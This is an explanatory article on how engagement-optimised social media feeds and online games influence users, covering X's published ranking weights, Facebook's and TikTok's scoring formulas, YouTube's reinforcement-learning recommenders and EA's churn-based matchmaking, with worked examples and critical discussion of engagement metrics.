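# How engagement-optimised social media feeds and games influence their users

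## What does it mean to say that feeds and games influence people unsupervised?

Social media feeds and many online games show different things to different people. Two friends who open Instagram at the same moment see different videos, and if they open Roblox, a platform where people play games built by other users, they see different games on the home page. The selection is made by a recommender system, a program that chooses and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond to them. The items can be posts, videos, songs, games or discount offers, and in some competitive games similar software picks the opponents. Roblox had 132 million daily users in early 2026 and millions of games to show them, according to Roblox's *Optimizing Discovery* (2026). No editorial staff could make that many selections by hand, so nearly every choice reaches the user without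 any person having looked at it.

The predictions are based on records of what people did before. eSafety's *Influencers, ideology and impact* (2026), a guide for parents from Australia's online safety regulator, lists likes, comments, follows, shares, watch time, pauses and searches. Pauses are recorded even though people don't pause over a video to tell a company something. All of this is called engagement, which means measured use of a product, such as clicks, replies, minutes watched, sessions, days on which the user came back and money spent. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a long review of how these systems work and what they should aim at, defines engagement more carefully as behaviour that arises in the normal course of using a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. They can be wrong about this, because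 a click or a minute watched may not reflect any value, or may reflect value to the company but not to the user.

For games, Roblox counts playtime, days played, sessions, days on which friends deliberately play together, days on which a player spends, and the amount spent in Robux, the platform's currency. Roblox's *Recommended For You Algorithm Improvements That Better Value Long-Term Retention* lists these measures for the developers whose games Roblox ranks.

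### Why companies measure engagement

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, charges most of its users nothing and sells advertisers the space between posts, so users who stay longer see more ads. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 26% year on year. On an earnings call a year earlier, Meta (2025) credited its recommendation systems with increasing time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads by 10%. Almost immediately afterwards, it said its short-video product was bringing in $50 billion a year.

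Roblox is free to join and earns money mainly when players buy Robux. In its letter to shareholders for the second quarter of 2026, Roblox (2026) reported 123 million daily users and 29 billion hours of play, an average of more than two and a half hours a day per user. Bookings, roughly the money players paid in during the quarter, depend on both hours played and spending per hour. They grew by 8%, which was at the low end of the company's forecast because spending per hour had slipped. A business like this needs to know how many people come, how long they stay, whether they return and what they buy.

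Engagement is also easy to measure. Apps can record taps and minutes from every user within seconds and at almost no cost, whereas an app's effect on somebody's month shows up late, if at all. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) examined how several platforms had tried to build values into their rankings and found that they mostly followed the same steps: people name an outcome they care about, turn it into a metric, and use the metric to adjust the recommendations. Any part of the outcome that the metric leaves out has no further effect on the product.

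### The two loops

Two cycles of measurement and adjustment, one inside the other, drive these products. The inner cycle runs each time the product chooses what to show a user next, which is a video in a feed and may be an opponent or an offer in a game. A model uses what the company knows about the user and the options to predict the user's response to each one, and the product shows the option that scores best. The company logs whether the user watches, skips, keeps playing or pays, and uses that data to train the next version of the model.

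The outer loop changes the system itself, for example by giving the model a new signal, altering the layout or sending a notification at another hour. To find out whether a change helps, companies run A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions on live users. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes the procedure at Microsoft. The company splits users into groups at random, shows each person the same version on every visit, and compares the groups on an agreed measure, the "overall evaluation criterion". On Microsoft's property site, where the criterion was revenue per user, the team tested six designs of a "Find a home" box, and the winner brought in almost 10% more.

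Experts are poor at guessing the results. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were designed to improve. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter from a textbook on these experiments, describes a simple change to the advertisements on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that nobody made for months. It then raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Bing (2013) wrote that it was "not uncommon" for an experiment to unintentionally raise or lower revenue by 1%. Developing products this way is more like breeding than architecture, because people produce variants and keep the ones that do well, often without knowing why they do better.

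Feeds and games share both loops, but game operators control more. A feed's operator ranks what other people have made, while a game's operator also sets the rules, the odds and the rewards. Roblox does some of each, since outside developers make the games and Roblox ranks them.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, write the two loops down as a pair of equations for YouTube. The inner one is

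$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D}; \theta, \Phi)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the ranking model's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the logs of past behaviour, and $\Phi$ for everything engineers set up around the model: its architecture, the method that trains it, and the definition of reward, meaning which user actions count as success and for how much. Training finds the weights that make the error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}$ as small as possible. The outer loop then searches for the best set-up:

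$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Phi} \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{G}(\Phi) \le C$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is what the company measures on live users, and the condition on $\mathcal{G}$ keeps things like training costs within a limit. The paper describes $\mathcal{M}$ as long-term user satisfaction in some places and as "north star business metrics" in others. It doesn't name the metrics, and the mathematics is the same under either description.

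A change can survive in the outer loop because it alters behaviour, even if nobody designed it to. One change at YouTube replaced Adagrad with RMSprop as the optimiser, the routine that adjusts a model's weights during training. That choice involves no theory of viewers. In live tests, RMSprop raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.06% and a metric for the page where it ran by 0.12%. Viewers were doing very slightly more of whatever those metrics count, and YouTube adopted the new routine. Gains that small are normal there. By the YouTube-wide metric, the changes from this project on average beat 64% of the launches that engineers had made in the traditional way over six months.

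No engineer proposed the swap, either. Wang and colleagues had built agents on Google's Gemini language models to do that work. One agent runs every five minutes, proposing changes, training candidate models and scoring them on logged data. Another ranks the candidates once a day, tests the best on live traffic and shuts down those that fail. Engineers supply the starting idea and review the metrics at the end. The team went from running a handful of experiments a week to about a hundred, spending about $20,000 on language-model use over six months. In one case an agent rewrote the definition of reward, adding a signal for whether the viewer was actively engaging with the site, and its version beat the one people had written.

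*RecHarness* (2026) lists several similar projects, and engineers are more involved in some than in others. In the system that *AutoLR* (2026) describes, agents do the research, coding and offline tests, but engineers still decide what to A/B test and what to release to all users.

### What makes influence unsupervised

Feeds and games influence people unsupervised when they affect users' behaviour in ways that the users did not explicitly choose, that no person selected, and that no one checks against the users' interests. This sense of "unsupervised" is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", the machine-learning term for finding patterns in unlabelled data. Many ranking models learn from labels that record what users did.

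All of this comes in degrees. Users choose a good deal, after all. They install the app, follow accounts and pick a game from the page. What they did not ask for is the extra 5% of time. People inside the company choose too, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* makes a point of it: teams pick the objectives and evaluate the results. But a team that asks for more watch time has not picked which change in viewers' habits will deliver it, and may never find out. (It is still answerable for having asked.)

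Checking probably varies most. Companies limit how much a test may change certain metrics, and YouTube can draw on about a hundred signals and combinations of signals for its reward, including answers to user surveys. The influence is supervised to the extent that somebody looks at such evidence and would drop a profitable change because of it.

An unsupervised effect need not be harmful. In April 2026 Roblox began to favour games that keep players over 28 days rather than 7. The company tested and announced the change and expected to lose some income for a while, but the effect on younger players was larger than it expected. Spending per hour fell, most among young players in the United States and Canada, who were also losing interest in the viral hits of 2025. Many parents would call that an improvement, but nobody had aimed for it, and the company reported it to shareholders as a shortfall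 in bookings. That August the company's chief growth officer, Ciancutti, told developers in *Boost Your Discovery by Building Games People Want to Play* that Roblox was testing a further update, which would favour games that players both return to and buy things in. Third-quarter bookings were $1.7 billion, 12% below the year before. Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) links the weak quarter to the recommendations, the fading of the 2025 hits and new safety tools, so the fall in bookings does not measure the effect of the algorithm alone.

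### Behaviour, wants and welfare

In arguments about feeds and games, people often conflate three questions: whether the system changes what users do, whether it changes what they want, and whether it leaves them better off.

A/B tests are a good way to find out whether a change to a feed or game affects what users do, because users are assigned to versions at random. It is harder to tell whether the change affects what they want. Someone who watches more cookery videos this month may have developed a taste for cookery, or may have always had it and only now be finding the videos. Davidson and Ye (2025) built a mathematical model in which users' opinions shift as they engage with recommended content and the recommendations then follow those opinions, and they ran it many times with random variation. A simulation can show how wants might change under assumed rules, but other evidence is needed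 to establish how often this happens to real users.

Whether people end up better off is a question about user welfare, meaning how well their lives go rather than how much they use a product. The usual shortcut is what economists call revealed preference, the inference that people want what they choose or engage with. Roblox reasons this way when it calls players returning to a game, bringing their friends and spending money "strong evidence" of a meaningful experience. The inference has some merit, since people don't usually return night after night to a game they hate. But *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives several ways it can fail: a person may reply to a post because it made them angry, click on it to find out what it is, or keep watching out of temptation. The paper still treats engagement as evidence, but some kinds as better evidence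 than others, with an explicit like worth more than a click.

The alternative is to ask people what they want, in a survey or through a "Not Interested" button. Their answers are called stated preferences. Companies may give these answers little weight. For example, one user complained under Roblox's announcement that whole genres kept returning to the home page however often they dismissed them. The answers can also be inaccurate, because people forget and like to sound respectable. Neither stated preferences nor those inferred from behaviour are the same as welfare. A viewer may say in a survey that she wants more news, then spend the evening watching clips of street fights, when she would be better off going to bed.

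During an experiment at Bing, a bug gave users very poor search results, and queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi and colleagues explain that people had to search again, and that they clicked more on the advertisements, which now looked relevant by comparison. Users' behaviour had changed a great deal and they were plainly worse off, but there is no reason to think that what they wanted had changed. Microsoft's researchers presented the case as a warning and recommended counting sessions per user, because satisfied people come back. Sessions per user is also a measure of engagement, and it suits search better than it suits a feed. Someone who searches has a task, so needing three queries where one would do is clearly a failure. But someone who opens a feed to see what is there usually has no task, so an extra half hour might be pleasure or might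 be the same kind of failure.

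## How does a feed decide what to show next?

A chronological feed needs very little software because it only collects posts from the accounts a user follows and puts the newest at the top. A ranked feed may show anything that anybody has posted lately, and it has to choose in the time the app takes to open. Running a good model on every post would be far too slow, so companies first use quick, rough methods to cut millions of posts to a few thousand, then use a slower model to put those in order. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* quotes Twitter's 2023 description of its own stages, which are to fetch candidate posts, rank them and then filter them.

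X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform to study. It is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

### From a few thousand posts to 35

When a user opens the "For You" feed, X looks up what they have recently liked, replied to and shared, and which accounts they follow. According to the notes to its code, X then gathers candidate posts mainly by taking posts by followed accounts from a store of recent posts and searching the whole platform for posts by strangers (X, 2026). For that search, one neural network turns the user's history into a long list of numbers, and another does the same for each post. The search multiplies each number in the user's list by the matching number in the post's list, adds up the products and returns the posts with the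 highest totals. Training adjusts both networks so that the posts a user engages with get high totals. X then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from an account the user has blocked or muted.

A larger model, Phoenix, estimates how likely the user is to respond to each remaining post in various ways. X's notes from May 2026 list fifteen responses, including liking, replying, opening a photo, pausing on the post, tapping "not interested" and reporting it. The list has grown since, but readers of the code disagree about how much. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted blog post about the August 2026 code, counts about sixty predictions. The commentator Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, counts 31 scores in the code from early December.

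X combines the predictions into one score with a weighted sum:

$$S(u,i) = \sum_{a} w_a \, P(a \mid u, i)$$

Here $P(a \mid u, i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ will take action $a$ on post $i$, and $w_a$ is the weight of that action. The model learns the probabilities from logs of past behaviour, while the company sets the weights according to how much it wants users to take each action. Likes and replies have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

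X then adjusts the scores, according to the blog's account of the August code. If one author has several candidate posts, the best keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the one after that 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts by accounts the user follows. X may also lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place, and it reorders the ranking to separate similar posts.

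The top 50 posts then go through checks for things like spam and gore. A post from an account the user doesn't follow has to pass 26 checks that a post from a followed account can skip, so X may show a post to a follower but hide it from someone else. The feed delivers 35 posts, and the other 15 replace any that fail. Finally, X places the ads, sometimes moving ordinary posts so that no ad appears beside something unpleasant.

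### A quarrel and a photograph

In 2023 Twitter published the weights its recommendation algorithm gave to different user actions. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. According to Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a reply that the post's author engaged with had a weight of 75, and a report had a weight of roughly −369.

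Suppose the feed is scoring two posts for a user who keeps dogs. One is a photograph of a garden, and the other is a sneering remark about dog owners. The probabilities in the table are invented, and a real score would have many more terms.

| Response | Photograph | Quarrel | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 30% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 1% | 6% | 13.5 | 5 |
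| Reply that the author engages with | 0.2% | 1% | 75 | none listed |
| Report | 0% | 0.1% | −369 | −234 |

With the 2023 weights, the scores are:

$$S_{\text{photo}} = 0.30(0.5) + 0.01(13.5) + 0.002(75) = 0.435$$

$$S_{\text{quarrel}} = 0.05(0.5) + 0.06(13.5) + 0.01(75) - 0.001(369) = 1.216$$

The user is six times as likely to like the photograph, but the quarrel scores almost three times as high. Almost all of the quarrel's score comes from replies, and the formula has no term for what a reply contains, so an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. The chance that the user will report the quarrel lowers its score, but that chance would have to triple, to about 0.3%, before the photograph scored higher.

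With the August 2026 weights, the order reverses. The photograph scores 0.2 and the quarrel 0.091, although the user and the predictions are the same. But X also had a bonus for original posts by "mutuals", people who follow the user and whom the user follows back. The bonus, presumably meant to encourage conversation among friends, raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. If both authors are mutuals, the photograph scores 0.35 and the quarrel 0.991, so the quarrel ranks first again.

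The weights multiply the predicted probability of each action, not the number of likes or reports a post already has. After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to a comment in X's code, rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. Reports and replies are both much rarer than likes, so part of the gap between the reply weight of 13.5 and the like weight of 0.5 compensates for that rarity. The example therefore depends on the quarrel having a predicted reply probability well above the usual.

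Tripling a post's score doesn't necessarily triple its audience. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the effect on reach could have been smaller or larger than the multiplier, because reach depends on how users respond and on how the system then responds to them.

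X seems to have noticed the problem with replies. In November 2026 it added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and Mick reports that by early December its servers were checking those labels while building the feed. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's ranking. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because one of its switches is missing from the public code. Another rule, called "negativity" in the code, would cut the ranking scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they draw unusually many reposts relative to their likes. It was still switched off in December.

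The penalty for "not interested" has also grown, from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. Even at the August figure, a 2% chance that the dog owner taps the button would take 0.86 off the quarrel's score and put the photograph first again. The penalty works only if people use the button often enough for the model to learn when they will. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed still wrongly treated outrage as a sign of interest.

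### What changed in the published code

X's 2023 system was a patchwork of services with hundreds of "features", facts about users and posts that engineers had chosen by hand for the models to use. A few of these labelled an author as a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, who owns the company. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released a replacement in January 2026 and that Musk promised updates every four weeks. The new ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from the language model Grok-1. It processes the user's past actions as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. X wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

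The hand-set weights remained, however. Machine Learning At Scale found a weighted sum of 22 actions in the May 2026 code. The notes to that release give the formula without numbers, and X added the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). Copying a link had a weight of 20, and a like had a weight of 0.5. By December, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708.

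Another change is that X now predicts how long people will look at a post. The 2023 formula apparently ignored whether someone would pause on a post, which Narayanan was glad to find because rewarding pauses promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. In August, each predicted second was worth 0.004, so 125 seconds counted for as much as a like that was certain to happen. That reward is small, but it may grow. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that Musk said in October that X was working on better predictions of viewing time and of whether people finish reading a post.

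### From clicks to watch time to comments

Other companies, including YouTube, had already been through something similar. YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click, and uploaders learned to use misleading titles and lurid thumbnails. In 2012 the company switched to favouring watch time. Covington, Adams and Sargin, three Google engineers, describe a later version in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). They trained the ranking model to distinguish videos that people had clicked from those they had passed over, and weighted each click by how long the person then watched.

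Suppose YouTube shows two videos 100 times each. Twenty people click the one with the lurid thumbnail and give up after 30 seconds, for a total of 10 minutes. Five people click the other and watch for eight minutes each, for a total of 40. Ranking by clicks would put the lurid video first, even though people spent four times as long watching the other. Ranking by watch time corrects for thumbnails that promise more than the video delivers, but it also gives creators a reason to make videos longer and harder to leave, whether or not viewers are glad they watched. YouTube later added surveys. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, one of its engineering executives, wrote that the company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only highly rated viewing as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict how other viewers would answer.

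In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Hagey and Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* obtained internal documents showing how many points the feed gave each type of interaction, and reported them in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth thirty.

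These weights have the same weakness as Twitter's 13.5 for replies, and Facebook employees noticed it. Company researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards attacks, and one party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. Those are the parties' own accounts, and parties have other reasons to attack each other. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. That is fair, but its researchers had made a much narrower claim. Staff proposed to stop boosting posts that were predicted to spread through long chains of reshares, and the company did so for civic and health information. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to go further if it meant a material loss of meaningful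 social interactions, as measured by the points.

*Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Merrill and Oremus, *Washington Post*, 2021) reports that Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji in steps until it reached zero in September 2020, after its data scientists had linked the emoji to misinformation and low-quality news.

Facebook and Twitter both began with people choosing whom to follow. TikTok's main feed needs no such choice, because watching or swiping away a short video already gives the system something to learn from. In *How TikTok Recommends Videos #ForYou* (2020), the company wrote that finishing a longer video is a strong sign of interest and that an author's follower count is not a direct factor in ranking. A leaked internal document, which Ben Smith described in the *New York Times* in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021), gave a simplified formula:

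$$P_{\text{like}}V_{\text{like}} + P_{\text{comment}}V_{\text{comment}} + E_{\text{playtime}}V_{\text{playtime}} + P_{\text{play}}V_{\text{play}}$$

TikTok's formula is the same weighted sum as X's, with each $V$ as a weight and $E_{\text{playtime}}$ as the expected viewing time. TikTok stands out for how much it can learn from someone who never taps anything. A person who watches two hundred short videos in an evening supplies two hundred measurements of interest, even without liking, following or commenting. Social Media Today credits TikTok with popularising the "For You" approach and observes that it steers people away from following accounts altogether. X has also adopted this approach and made "For You" the default.

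### Choosing for the next visit

All these formulas score a post by the response to that post. But a video can be mildly interesting in itself and still lead someone to a series they will watch for months, while a shocking clip can hold them for a minute and leave them ready to close the app. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software learns from the consequences of its choices, offers a way to count what happens afterwards. The system chooses an action (a video) in a given state (what it knows about the user so far) and receives a reward, such as minutes watched. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of this reward and all later ones:

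$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next response matters, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, a visit next week counts nearly as much as a click now. A later visit counts however the system brings it about, even if it does so by changing what the user wants.

The difficulty is where to learn from. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself, but it can't practise on millions of viewers without annoying them, so companies use logs of what an older system showed. Those logs are lopsided, since they contain plenty of evidence about videos the old system favoured and little about the rest. Chen, Beutel and colleagues, in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019), describe a correction they built for YouTube, which weights each logged choice by the ratio

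$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ is the probability that the old system would choose video $a$ in state $s$ and $\pi$ is the new system's probability. If the old system showed a video one time in a thousand and the new one would show it one time in a hundred, each logged success with it counts ten times. Very large ratios make the training unstable, so the engineers cap them and accept some bias in return. In live tests, the method increased the time people spent watching.

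Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has used reinforcement learning to set the weights. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai et al., 2023) describes a system in which ordinary models predict likes, viewing time and other responses, and a learning agent sets how much each prediction counts for each user. The agent's reward depends on how soon the user opens the app again. In such a system, engineers choose the goal of bringing users back sooner, but nobody decides how much a comment is worth, even in the loose sense in which somebody at Facebook decided on thirty points.

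A company can also look further ahead without any of this machinery, as Roblox did with its switch to 28-day retention.

### Recommenders built like language models

Engineers began using transformers in these systems because a viewing history is a sequence, like a sentence. A recommender can predict a user's next action from their earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word from the words before it. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai et al., 2024) reports that a recommender of this kind at Meta, with 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), improved the company's metrics by 12.4% in live tests. It also kept getting better with more computing power, as language models do.

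X's Phoenix belongs to this family, but it scores each post using the user's history and not the other candidates. A post therefore gets the same score whichever posts it competes with, and X can store scores and reuse them for about three minutes. This is one reason refreshing the feed may bring back much the same posts. The scores also don't account for repetition, so if nine of the ten highest-scoring posts make the same joke, a separate step has to space them out.

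Some newer systems generate recommendations much as a chatbot generates words. Engineers first give every video a short code, learned from its content, so that similar videos have similar codes. A model trained on people's viewing histories then writes out the code of the video to show next. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes one such model, which replaces the separate stages of gathering and ranking. It handled about a quarter of the requests in the company's two main apps. Time spent rose by 0.54% in one app and 1.24% in the other, and the model cost roughly a tenth as much to run as the older system. YouTube's version starts from a language model that has already learned from ordinary text. *PLUM* (2025) describes how researchers trained Google's Gemini further on viewing data until it could produce the codes of videos.

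Language models also do smaller jobs around the ranking. X, for example, uses them to categorise posts and detect spam. Better models make the predictions more accurate, and generated recommendations may not need an explicit sum. These changes don't determine what the system should aim for, and Kuaishou still reports its success in terms of time spent.

### What outsiders cannot see

X's weights have been public since August 2026, and anybody can see how they change. Outsiders cannot see the current weights at Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. They know about Facebook's weights only from leaks that are years old.

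The weights are of limited use without the probabilities they multiply, which depend on the trained model and its training data. X has released a miniature Phoenix that people can run, but not the full model's learned parameters. *What's missing* (2026) lists other things X has withheld: the advertising auction, the code that assembles a user's history, and the instructions it gives the language models that classify posts. Companies have a good reason to withhold the training data, since it consists of what named people read and watched, but it is also the most informative part. Narayanan argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

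The move to transformers has made published code less revealing in one respect. The 2023 code contained a line that singled out Musk's posts. A model that had learned to favour them would contain only billions of numbers, with no such line to point to. For this reason, Gregor Wiedemann says in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the newer release is less transparent than it looks. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the January version was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency. X has since published much more, including the weights, but still not enough for anyone to reproduce a real user's feed.

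X has not published its A/B tests either. It raised the penalty for "not interested" four times between August and December, and presumably tested each change on live users. All five values of the penalty are public, but only X knows what the people in those tests did differently and whether it measured anything about them besides engagement.

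## How do games choose opponents and difficulty to keep people playing?

A competitive game chooses opponents from the people waiting to play, so any win it arranges for one player in a one-on-one match is a loss for the other. Most matchmaking, the automatic choice of opponents and teammates, tries to pair people of equal skill, on the assumption that players like fair games. In 2017, researchers mostly from the games company Electronic Arts (EA) found that fair games often don't keep people playing, and they developed a way to choose opponents based on the risk that each player will leave.

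### Matching by skill

Matching by skill starts with a rating. In the Elo system, which began in chess, the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A common version gives player A, with rating $R_A$, this chance of beating player B:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above their opponent should win 76% of the time. After the match, both ratings move in proportion to how surprising the result was, so the favourite might gain 5 points for winning and lose 15 for losing. Among later systems, Glicko also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and TrueSkill can rate people who play in teams.

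Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) explains how the company uses skill ratings to match players in Call of Duty, its series of shooting games. Every five seconds, the software takes each waiting player, sorts the others by location, skill and type of controller, and tries to build a match from the nearest. The longer a player waits, the wider the range of skill the software accepts. It gives more weight to a good connection and a short wait than to an even match.

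In early 2024 Activision loosened skill-based matchmaking for half of its North American players without telling them, according to VGC's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024). Fewer players came back within 14 days in nine of the ten skill groups. Only the best tenth, who now had weaker opponents, returned more often. Activision also tested tighter matching, which reduced quitting mid-match for 90% of players but made the game worse for the best ones. The company did not adopt it.

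Activision matches players by skill, but it decides how much skill should count partly by measuring how many players return. Engagement is the goal when Activision tests changes to its matchmaking system, and EA researchers proposed making it the goal when choosing opponents for each match, too.

### Matching by the risk of leaving

In *EOMM* (short for "engagement optimized matchmaking"), Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) used data from a popular EA game to count how many players stopped playing for at least seven days after each sequence of wins (W), losses (L) and draws (D). The newest result appears to come last in each sequence.

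| Last three results | Players who then stopped |
|---|---|
| DLW, LLW, LDW, DDD | 2.6–2.7% |
| WWW | 3.7% |
| DLL, LWL, LDL | 4.6–4.7% |
| WWL | 4.9% |
| LLL | 5.1% |

Players who had lost three matches in a row were almost twice as likely to stop playing as those who had lost two and then won. Players who had won all three were not the least likely to stop, and those who had won two and then lost were nearly as likely to stop as those who had lost all three. Matchmaking based only on skill can't take these patterns into account.

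EOMM works in three steps. A skill model first predicts how likely each result is if players $i$ and $j$ meet. A second model predicts each player's churn risk, the probability that they will stop playing for a set time, after each possible result. Together they give the expected churn of the pair:

$$c(s_i,s_j) + c(s_j,s_i) \approx \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid \mu_i, \mu_j)\,\big[\,c(s_i,o) + c(s_j,\bar{o})\,\big]$$

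Here $s_i$ is what the company knows about player $i$, including recent results, and $\mu_i$ is the player's skill rating. The result is $o$ for player $i$ and $\bar{o}$ for player $j$, so a win for one is a loss for the other.

The third step treats the waiting players as points in a graph, with a line between every two of them and the pair's expected churn written on the line. The software looks for the set of pairs $\mathcal{M}$ that includes everybody once and has the lowest total:

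$$\mathcal{M}^* = \arg\min_{\mathcal{M}} \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{M}} \big[\,c(s_i,s_j) + c(s_j,s_i)\,\big]$$

The set of pairings with the lowest total risk of players quitting (churn) is a minimum weight perfect matching, which fast algorithms can find. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues mention that a company could replace churn with another measure, such as playing time or spending, without changing the rest of the method.

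### Four players

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee are waiting for a match. Ana and Ben are strong players who have each just lost twice. Cal and Dee are weaker and have each just won twice. Equally matched players each win half the time, a strong player beats a weak one 80% of the time, and nobody draws. These odds are invented, but the risks of leaving come from EA's table. Ana and Ben each have a 2.6% risk of leaving if they win the next match and a 5.1% risk if they lose. For Cal and Dee, the risks are 3.7% and 4.9%.

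If Ana plays Ben, one of them wins and the other loses, so the line between them has a total risk of 2.6 + 5.1 = 7.7. The line between Cal and Dee has a total of 3.7 + 4.9 = 8.6. If Ana plays Cal, she has an 80% chance of winning, so her expected risk is 0.8(2.6) + 0.2(5.1) = 3.10 and his is 0.2(3.7) + 0.8(4.9) = 4.66, for a total of 7.76. The other three mixed pairs also total 7.76.

| Pairing | Ana and Ben, each | Cal and Dee, each | Total |
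|---|---|---|---|
| Fair: Ana–Ben, Cal–Dee | 3.85% | 4.30% | 16.30 |
| EOMM: Ana–Cal, Ben–Dee | 3.10% | 4.66% | 15.52 |

Ana against Ben is the best single match available, but it leaves Cal with Dee, which is the worst, so the software compares how many players each set of matches would lose in total. It chooses two lopsided matches. In a thousand such foursomes, about 155 people would leave instead of 163. A win does more to keep Ana playing than to keep Cal playing, so the system picks matches that raise her chance of winning and lower his.

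### The simulated gain

Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues tested EOMM in a simulation based on 36.9 million matches. They filled a waiting pool with players from the data, paired them, drew the results at random and counted how many would play again within eight hours. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pool size.

| Players waiting | Kept by skill matching | Kept by random matching | Kept by EOMM |
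|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.52 | 51.81 | 51.90 |
| 200 | 103.96 | 103.97 | 104.24 |
| 300 | 156.05 | 156.09 | 157.50 |
| 400 | 207.43 | 207.09 | 209.37 |
| 500 | 259.24 | 259.65 | 261.19 |

The researchers put the average advantage over skill matching at 0.7% per round, excluding the pool of 100, where skill matching did better. They said this would compound to 15% over twenty rounds, since $1.007^{20} \approx 1.15$. But nearly half the simulated players leave in each round. At that rate, only two or three in a million would still be playing after twenty rounds, so a 15% increase would add less than one player per million.

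The test also favours EOMM because it used the same model to choose the pairs and to decide who left, so EOMM's predictions could not be wrong. With real players, some would be wrong, and the gain would probably be smaller.

### Players who quit after losing streaks

Engagement Optimized Matchmaking (EOMM) plans only one match ahead. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, by Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei in *Management Science*, works out how a company should match players when all later matches count too. In its simplest model, players are either strong or weak, strong players always beat weak ones, and anyone who loses twice in a row quits for good. If players are matched only with others of the same skill, a player who has just won survives another five rounds on average, and one who has just lost survives three.

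When a game pairs a strong player who has just lost with a weak player who has just won, the strong player wins, the weak player loses, and neither quits. If skill matching then resumes, the strong player can expect to survive six rounds, counting this one, instead of three. The weak player can expect to survive four instead of five. Together they gain two rounds, though the weak player loses one. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei found that the best policy makes as many of these matches as possible.

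They also fitted a more realistic version of the model to 5.4 million games from Lichess, a chess website. The best policy raised engagement by 4% to 6% over skill matching, while random matching lowered it by about 2% to 6%. These figures are also simulated, because Lichess did not try the policy on players. In the model, players who keep losing eventually quit under any policy, so the total gain is finite.

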